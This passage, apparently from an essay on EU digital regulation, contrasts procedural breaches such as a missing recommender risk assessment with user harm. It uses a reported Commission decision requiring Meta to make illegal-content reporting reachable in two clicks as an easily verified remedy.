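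A company can also break the law without harming anyone. The Act requires a risk assessment before a major change to a recommender, so a company that launches one without it is in breach even if users like the change. This rule makes sense because, like restaurant hygiene inspections, it lets regulators act before anyone is harmed. But an auditor who finds that an assessment is missing learns only about the company's diligence, not about its users.

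Breaches of this kind are the easiest to put right. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reported that the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026. Within four months, Facebook and Instagram users must be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Nobody had to establish how much the extra clicks had harmed users, and anyone with an account will be able to check whether Meta has complied. A comparable commitment from TikTok on repeated videos would need a maximum number, a definition of "similar", and a reason for drawing the line there.
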